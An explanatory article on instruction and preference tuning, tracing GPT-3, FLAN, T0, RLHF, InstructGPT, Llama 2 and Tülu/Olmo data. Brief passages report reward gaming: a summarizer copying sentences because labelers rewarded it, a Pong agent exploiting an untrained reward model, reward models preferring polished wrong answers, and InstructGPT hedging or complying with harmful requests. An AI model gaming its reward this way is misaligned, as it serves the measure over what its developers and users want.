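# Instruction tuning and preference tuning: how a pretrained language model is made into a chat model

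## What a pretrained language model does with a request

Instruction tuning and preference tuning are two stages of training that turn a language model into a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. After pretraining, its first and largest training run, a language model continues whatever text it is given. It will continue the opening of a news story with more of the story, but it may follow a question with an answer or, just as easily, with another question. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model further on requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning then trains it on judgments about which answers to the same request are better. Post-training is the general term for all training after pretraining.

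Each stage needs its own kind of data. Pretraining uses ordinary text in huge quantities: web pages, books, code. Instruction tuning uses pairs of a request and an answer, which people write or other models generate. Preference tuning uses comparisons between answers, and the judge may be a person or another model. A small project from 2026 shows the whole sequence in an unusual setting. The developers of talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* pretrained a model on 260 billion tokens (roughly, word pieces) of English from before 1931, tuned it on request-and-answer pairs that they extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and finished with preference tuning, using a language model as the judge. The later stages are tiny next to the first. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 went through 5.93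 trillion tokens in pretraining, while post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family took 45 billion, less than 1% of that. (Another 150 billion went into midtraining, a late part of base-model training on selected data.)

### Predicting the next token

A language model works in tokens, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 1* as chunks of words. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often several. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or picks the most likely one, as the RLHF Book's *Course Prereqs* explains. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

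The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, and pretraining adjusts the model so that real text becomes probable. In the notation of the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next in a training text, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. This is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; if it gave 0.01, the token adds 4.61. Training nudges the parameters to bring the total down.

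The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, but the easiest way to lower the loss is often to learn something that looks like knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then starts a worked solution. To predict the remaining digits well, a model needs some procedure for multiplication.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the usual example of such a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team trained this network of 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60% of the mix, and the rest came from a second web collection, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The team drew more heavily on the sources it rated higher, so the training data included Wikipedia 3.4 times over but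 less than half of the Common Crawl material. The run was modest by current standards. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, an open model from 2026, was trained on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, more than fifty times as many.

A model at this point, before any instruction or preference tuning, is a base model.

### A request is just more text

A base model treats a request like any other text, as the beginning of a document to continue. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* uses the prompt (the text a user supplies) "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists.

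In the best-known real example, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts in French instead of a story: one about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods, one about a young man's adventure in a distant era, and one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is quite a good continuation, since the language is right, the themes fit, and a writing prompt on a web page may well have others below it. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on example answers and human comparisons, began a story about a lost and exhausted frog.

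In the same set of examples, the researchers showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its variables was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, and stopped, as if it were completing an exam paper. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the point but did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the program question about half the time. So part of the problem is that the user cannot predict which sort of document the model will continue.

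A base model also does not reliably stop when it has completed a request. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on Python code from GitHub. When asked for one function, Codex would finish it and continue with more functions and statements, so the team cut off its output where a new definition began.

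### Few-shot prompting

To work around this, a user can write a document whose likely continuation is the answer. Brown and colleagues did this systematically. Their "few-shot" prompts contain solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unsolved case. "One-shot" prompts contain a single example, and "zero-shot" prompts contain none, only an instruction or the bare task. The model's parameters don't change in any of these settings. Accuracy on four tests shows how much the examples can matter.

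| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

LAMBADA shows fairly clearly how examples in the prompt help. The correct completion is always the last word of a sentence, but the passage alone doesn't indicate this, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations that are good English. A series of fill-in-the-blank examples indicates that only one word is wanted. One example is evidently too few, since it lowers the score below the zero-shot figure. Examples also almost triple accuracy on WebQuestions, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike GPT-3's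 training data. They leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining.

A prompt can also set up a conversation. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which the prompt contained fourteen dialogues with a helpful assistant, followed by the user's request and the start of the assistant's turn. The most likely continuation is then a helpful reply, so the base model acts as a rudimentary chatbot. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the character that chat models present, used a simpler version of this method to get base models to describe themselves. Base models are not trained to take turns, so the researchers wrote the opening words of a self-description and let the model finish it.

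Prompts like these take up space, and good ones are hard to find. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, including any examples in the prompt. To compare GPT-3 fairly with InstructGPT, two OpenAI researchers competed to find the best text to put before users' instructions, each spending an hour on the search.

### Base models after GPT-3

GPT-3's behaviour is a poor guide to many current base models. Arcee AI states that most "base" releases have some instruction data mixed into their pretraining, so it also published an early checkpoint of its own model, taken after 10 trillion tokens of training without any instruction data. Researchers have few such models to choose from. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, remarks that many companies now share only their fine-tuned models.

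In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models answer a question or merely continue it. They gave several models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text and had another model judge the outputs. The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. Both it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered more often when the question was placed in a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The researchers guess that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers. If so, the Qwen2.5 models were partly instruction-tuned during pretraining, and experiments that start from them do not start from an untuned model.

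### How researchers measure the change

**Benchmark accuracy** is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. For multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues computed the probability GPT-3 gave to each option as a continuation, in most cases adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice, rather than asking it to pick one. A base model can score well this way even if, when generating text freely, it would have added another option instead of answering.

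**Win rate** is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. It suits open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a story about a frog. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%. A win rate therefore depends on the opponent. It also depends on the judges, and the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers are, so a model that is only slightly better on every request can still win 100% of comparisons.

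**Pass@k** is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Measuring it requires an automatic check, such as unit tests for a program. On 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. One of the problems shown in their paper had a success probability of 0.005 per attempt, which gives a hundred independent attempts a 39% chance of including a success.

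Drawing exactly $k$ answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of $k$ would contain at least one of them. For a single problem, that chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and pass@k is the average over all problems. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@1 comes to 0.20 and pass@5 to 0.78.

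*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. Training can raise one while lowering the other, so whether the model has improved depends on its intended use. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 10% of attempts, then after training solve one every time and the other never. Its pass@1 would rise from 10% to 50%, while its pass@64 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

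Results at large values of $k$ need some caution. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) carried the measure over from code to mathematics, where the check usually covers only the final answer, so a model with many attempts may reach the right number by wrong reasoning. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) discusses two remedies. CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt only if its written reasoning is also correct. Cover@τ counts a problem only if the model solves it in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, so one lucky answer among many attempts is not enough.

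**KL divergence** (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so how far training has moved a model. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by each outcome's probability under $P$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier that outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model responds to a request with an answer half the time and with another question half the time, and after further training it answers 90% of the time. With the trained model as $P$ and the earlier one as $Q$, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters. If the earlier model had answered only 1% of the time, the divergence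 would be 3.82, because the trained model would now mostly produce something the earlier one almost never did. Preference tuning commonly uses this quantity as a penalty to keep the model close to a frozen earlier copy. It measures only how far the model has moved from that copy, so a large value can also mean the model has become worse.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

These measures differ in what they capture. A model's default behaviour is what it does with a plain request under ordinary settings, and a win rate on users' requests mostly measures this. Its ability is what it can do under some prompt, or within some reasonable number of attempts. GPT-3's default response to the French request was a list of prompts, but that is weak evidence about whether it could write a frog story. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 can follow instructions in other languages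 when prompted more carefully.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) points out that one successful prompt proves a model has an ability, but a failed prompt proves very little, because a different one might have succeeded. In the mathematics scores that Liu and colleagues collected, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five benchmarks when given the bare question, 26.5% with the chat format of its own model family, 23.8% with four solved examples, and 0.0% with the user-and-assistant description that had helped the Llama and DeepSeek models. A researcher who tried only the last prompt would have concluded that the model could do no mathematics, and would then have credited any later training with teaching it.

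For the same reason, comparing a base model with its tuned version can easily exaggerate what the tuning did. The 14-point gap between InstructGPT's two win rates roughly indicates how much a good prompt alone helped. Often nobody has run the fairer comparison, against a well-prompted base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares a small Qwen3 model's answers to introspective questions before and after post-training. The base model produced gibberish when the questions came in chat format, so it received them as plain text, while the tuned model received them in chat format. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and in 34% of the tuned model's. Some of that gap may come from the difference in format, as the paper acknowledges. A cleaner test, which the paper does not include, would have given the base model few-shot examples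 in a matching format.

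## How the recipe was assembled, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Few-shot prompting made GPT-3 useful mainly to people willing to write solved examples. Meanwhile, researchers were looking for ways to train a model to follow a plain request without examples. Teams at Google and in an international collaboration fine-tuned models on dozens of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Others, at OpenAI and later Anthropic, trained models on people's choices between outputs. In early 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT combined instructions and comparisons in one training sequence, and ChatGPT followed that November.

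### Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions

By 2021 researchers had many datasets for particular language tasks, such as translating sentences or judging whether a film review is positive, and they usually fine-tuned a separate model on each. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instead fine-tuned one Google model of 137 billion parameters on a mixture of examples from 62 datasets, and called the method instruction tuning. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned an example into a request with an answer. A translation pair, for instance, became a request to translate a sentence into French, followed by the French translation. Some templates reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews also supplied requests to write a review.

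A model that does well on tasks it was trained on may not have learned to follow instructions in general. To check, the team sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. For each cluster they wanted to test, they trained a separate copy of the model on the other clusters. The copy tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another) was trained on no inference data, and no paraphrasing data either, because the tasks are so similar. The team called these copies FLAN. Without any examples in the prompt, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts somewhat favour FLAN because they use whichever template worked best on a separate development set.

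Instruction tuning hardly helped on seven commonsense and coreference tests that already have the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of them. An instruction adds little to these tests because the task is already to continue the text.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether practice on many tasks was enough without instructions. They trained one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse on unseen types of task than the version trained with instructions. The test put the bare version at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had not seen instructions before the evaluation. But the version trained with names did worse even when it was tested with names.

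Instruction tuning improved results on unseen tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for models of 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the forty or so training tasks used up all of a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks. They did not test this explanation, and a similar experiment that appeared a month later gave a different result.

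Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used much the same method on an 11-billion-parameter model called T0. They trained a single main model and held out four whole types of task from its training. The prompts came from 36 contributors in eight countries, who were encouraged to be inventive. In one prompt, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The team reported the median result over all prompts instead of picking the best one.

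A smaller T0, with 3 billion parameters, also improved on unseen tasks. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from FLAN's because their base model was trained to fill in missing words before it was trained to continue text, or because their prompts were more varied. They tested neither explanation, but the harm FLAN showed at 8 billion parameters looks more like a result of its set-up than a general limit on small models.

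The same team checked how much GPT-3 depended on wording by giving it ten prompts for one inference test. The prompt that GPT-3's developers had used scored 58.8%. The other nine scored roughly at chance, with a median of 53%.

### Learning from comparisons

FLAN and T0 need a correct answer for every training example. A long post has no single correct summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already turned such judgments into a training method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), though for simulated robots and Atari games rather than language.

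A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices by scoring the behaviour in each clip. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the system tried out actions and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Writing a formula that rewards a good backflip would have been much harder. The reward model was needed because reinforcement learning takes far more judgments than people can supply. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did.

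When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, training sometimes led a system into behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on and could not score reliably. In Pong, one system learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this. Later work on language had to deal with the same problem.

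*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The researchers added a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The method needed little data for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text, and 86% when it was vivid description.

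Summaries turned out worse. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, skipping any irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The model had learned what the labelers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. On the Reddit posts, labelers picked the same one of four summaries as the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

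A year later much of the same team tried again with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them regularly how they were doing. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Training now began with fine-tuning the model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The team then trained a reward model on the labelers' comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm that InstructGPT would also use.

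The team mainly measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one by the post's author. A model of 1.3 billion parameters with the full training won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger with only the supervised step won 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. For models of 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods. After correcting for length, people still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to those by the posts' authors about 65% of the time.

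Stiennon and colleagues also explain why imitation alone might fall short. The supervised loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, since each is an unlikely token. It also trains the model to give some probability to every summary in the data, including the bad ones. Labelers who compare summaries can penalise an invented fact directly if they notice it.

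### Anthropic's assistants

Researchers at Anthropic applied comparisons to open-ended conversation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, criteria that OpenAI's researchers soon borrowed. The Anthropic team started with prompting alone, writing a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen dialogues that turns a base model into a rudimentary chatbot. To avoid supplying the prompt every time, they trained the model to give the same probabilities without it as with it, a method they called context distillation.

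Askell and colleagues also compared models that learned from rankings with models that learned by imitating good examples. The models that learned from rankings did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summaries, but there was little difference on tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. This experiment measured how well models could tell good answers from bad ones. Askell and colleagues expected that models better at this would also be more useful for training other models, but they did not show that in this experiment.

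Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this into practice with a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers chatted with it and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The team gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For about five weeks, it also retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly weekly and had crowdworkers chat with the new assistant, so that the comparisons reflected its current behaviour.

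Bai and colleagues never trained their assistant on human-written answers. They went directly from context distillation to reinforcement learning, which suggests that a good prompt can replace the supervised stage as a way to supply a reasonable starting point. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise treating this figure with caution. In a few test cases, their reward models gave a polished but subtly wrong answer a much higher score than an honest admission of ignorance. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model to make the judgments about harm.

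### InstructGPT's data and cost

InstructGPT's developers took their method from the summarization work and extended it to almost anything a customer might ask for. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out its models. At first, people rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because they knew these did not work well, so Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write the first prompts. They trained an early model on answers to these prompts, offered it to customers, and collected what the customers typed.

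About 40 contractors labelled the data, after a screening test of how well they recognised sensitive or harmful material. Their work went into three datasets.

| Stage | Prompts | Where the prompts came from | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | Customers and labelers | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Customers and labelers | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
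| PPO | 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing |

Ranking several answers at once is efficient because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. In the PPO stage, the reward model scored the answers, so no labelers were needed. The mix of requests was quite unlike that of FLAN or T0. Writing tasks made up 46% of the customers' prompts and brainstorming another 11%, while classification and question answering together made up about 18%.

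All this took far less computing than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining the original GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.) The figures leave out the labelers' pay and failed experiments, but even with a generous allowance for extra computing, the added training would take far less than pretraining GPT-3 did.

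### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the PPO models most, followed by the supervised model, GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time, so the comparison stage added a good deal. However, the PPO model had the benefit of many more human judgments than the supervised model, so its advantage could have come from the method or from the extra data. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how well the supervised model would have done if the same labelling budget had been spent entirely on written answers.

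In the result that attracted the most attention, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. On customers' requests, doing what the customer asked evidently mattered more to the labelers than GPT-3's extra knowledge.

Labelers also checked for invented content in tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the source text. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. Without that instruction it showed no improvement, and when prompted to write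 toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

To compare InstructGPT with earlier instruction tuning, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN data and another on about a million from the T0 data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and slightly worse than OpenAI's own supervised model, which had trained on answers to only 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks in academic datasets, which favour questions that a computer can mark, whereas customers mostly wanted something written. OpenAI's data also had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same source.

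InstructGPT still made odd mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories. When they asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspect they caused this hedging by instructing labelers to reward humility.

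### How far the preferences generalise

The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. More than 96% of the data was in English. The customers did not represent the general public either, since the first people on OpenAI's waiting list were its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so the data usually does not show where people would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a particular group's preferences, not to human values in general.

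The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, but these customers had used the same web page, and many had been writing for an earlier InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. It also hired new labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. These checks make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the tastes of the original 40 labelers. They are weaker evidence of what other people would prefer, because the new labelers came from the same agencies and the customers from the same waiting list.

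During training, the labelers put helpfulness first, even for potentially harmful requests, so InstructGPT usually did what it was told, including when the result could hurt someone. In the final evaluation, the labelers instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### From text-davinci to ChatGPT

OpenAI sold several instruction-following models under similar names, and for a while outsiders had to guess how it had trained them. Some assumed that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects that assumption, and the discussion below it relays the description of the training that OpenAI eventually published.

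| Model | Method |
|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers |
| text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 | "FeedME": supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with PPO against a reward model |

In FeedME, labelers decide which of the models' answers are good enough to imitate, and the rest are discarded. It uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, so experiments on text-davinci-002 are poor evidence about the effects of RLHF. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate those effects either, because OpenAI warned that different models may have had different training data. OpenAI's similarly named *davinci-002* is a separate base model.

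OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 (*Characteristic AI Agents via Large Language Models*, 2024). Its training closely followed that of the earlier InstructGPT, with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, and differed mainly in how OpenAI collected the data. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was also trained with RLHF, but by then OpenAI had stopped publishing the sizes of its datasets and the details of its training.

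### Open models take up the recipe

ChatGPT set off a race among laboratories, according to *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), and several released models that anyone could download and modify. One quick way to turn such a model into a chat model was to train it to imitate ChatGPT. The developers of Vicuna fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared online, which required no labelers.

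Meta repeated OpenAI's full sequence on a much larger scale and described it in unusual detail in *Llama 2* (2023). Its researchers began with public instruction data, including material from a successor to FLAN, but found much of it too poor or too uniform for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and commissioned their own, stopping at 27,540. A check of 180 examples showed that the model's answers were by then often as good as the ones people wrote, so the researchers shifted their effort to collecting comparisons between answers and gathered more than 1.4 million.

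The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and the team trained five successive versions of the chat model. In each round, labelers compared answers from recent versions, and the researchers updated two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which guided the training of the next version. Bai and colleagues took the same precaution. As in the Pong experiment, it is needed because a reward model becomes unreliable when the model it scores starts producing new kinds of answers.

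In the first four rounds, Meta's largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on the winners. This is close to FeedME, except that a reward model does the selecting instead of a person. The smaller models were also trained on the largest model's winning answers. The team added PPO only in the last round. The third version became worse at writing rhymes, apparently because it was trained only on answers from the version before it. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data largely solved the problem.

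How Llama 2-Chat compared with ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored it higher on both helpfulness and safety from the third version on. GPT-4, which the researchers considered more neutral, gave it a smaller lead, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters using a separate set of about 4,000 prompts found hardly any difference. The largest model won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. Those prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the rough equality covers only part of what people used ChatGPT for.

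Few other developers could pay for a million human comparisons. In October 2023 a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without human labelers. The team trained it first on dialogues that ChatGPT had generated, then on comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. They also replaced the reward model and PPO with DPO, which trains the model directly on the comparisons. A month later the Allen Institute for AI applied DPO to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters to make Tülu 2. Its instruction data included examples from the FLAN collection and people's conversations with ChatGPT.

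## Instruction tuning: the data and the training run

The Allen Institute for AI, which made Tülu 2, has also published the data and code behind its later models, so its reports cover instruction tuning in more detail than most. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) do the same for base models that the institute pretrained itself. Both teams collected prompts, obtained an answer to each, put every pair into a fixed format, trained on the answers and chose one of the resulting models.

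### Prompts

The Tülu 3 team first listed the skills it wanted the model to have, including mathematics, coding, recalling facts and refusing unsafe requests. It then searched public datasets for prompts that exercise those skills. It took 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and about 90,000 from a successor to FLAN. It left out ShareGPT, the collection of shared ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, because the users who shared them had not agreed to their use for training.

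Where public data ran short, the team had GPT-4o write new prompts. When a model writes thousands of mathematics problems, they soon start to resemble one another. To prevent this, the team used about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked GPT-4o for a problem to suit each person. This produced about 220,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming tasks.

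| Model | Prompts | Where the prompts came from | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 | Customers and labelers | Labelers |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,344 | Public datasets and GPT-4o | People, GPT-4o and other strong models |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | Much of the Tülu 3 data, plus new sets | People, GPT-4.1 and other strong models |

Tülu 3 has 72 times as many prompts as InstructGPT but trained on only about nine times as many examples, counting repeats, because InstructGPT went through its examples 16 times and Tülu 3 only twice. The content has also changed. Writing and brainstorming made up more than half of what InstructGPT's customers asked for, while mathematics and coding make up half of Tülu 3's prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct adds about 228,000 examples of using tools, such as a search engine, and 470,000 logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks.

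### Answers

InstructGPT's labelers wrote every answer by hand. A careful writer can demonstrate exactly the behaviour a developer wants, without copying another model's habits, but the work is slow and expensive. It is also no longer worth doing once the model writes as well as the people do, as Meta's researchers found with Llama 2. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, but large sets of model-written answers now work better on most tasks.

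For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept existing answers written by people or leading models. Where a weaker model had written the answers, or there were none, they generated new ones with GPT-4o. Model-written answers are cheap enough to replace when better ones become available, and the Olmo 3 team later replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Models can also generate answers in almost any quantity. To train an Nvidia model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026) used 4.4 million answers to competition mathematics problems, all from stronger open models.

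However, the new model also copies things the developer doesn't want. Ettinger and colleagues had to remove answers that mentioned other companies' models, and reasoning that contained a lot of Chinese text or reflected Chinese political values.

If a program can check the answers, it matters less who wrote them. For some of Olmo 3's coding data, the researchers sampled up to 16 answers per problem from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and kept those that passed a set of tests. Developers can also filter the model's own answers and train on them, as OpenAI did in FeedME and Meta did in the early rounds of Llama 2-Chat. They then don't need a stronger model to imitate, and the answers are already in a style the model can produce. But the quality of the data depends on the filter, because training on unfiltered answers also reinforces the model's mistakes.

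### The chat template

A conversation has several speakers, but a language model processes a single sequence of tokens. A chat template is the rule for converting the conversation into that sequence. It puts markers around each turn and labels the turn with a role. The usual roles are "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's answers. The table follows an example from the RLHF Book, in the order the model receives it.

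| Piece of the sequence | Content in the example | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker, the word "system", text, closing marker | An instruction to be friendly and talk like a pirate | No |
| Opening marker, the word "user", text, closing marker | A question about how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting | No |
| Opening marker, the word "assistant" | No text yet | No |
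| Text, closing marker | The answer | Yes |

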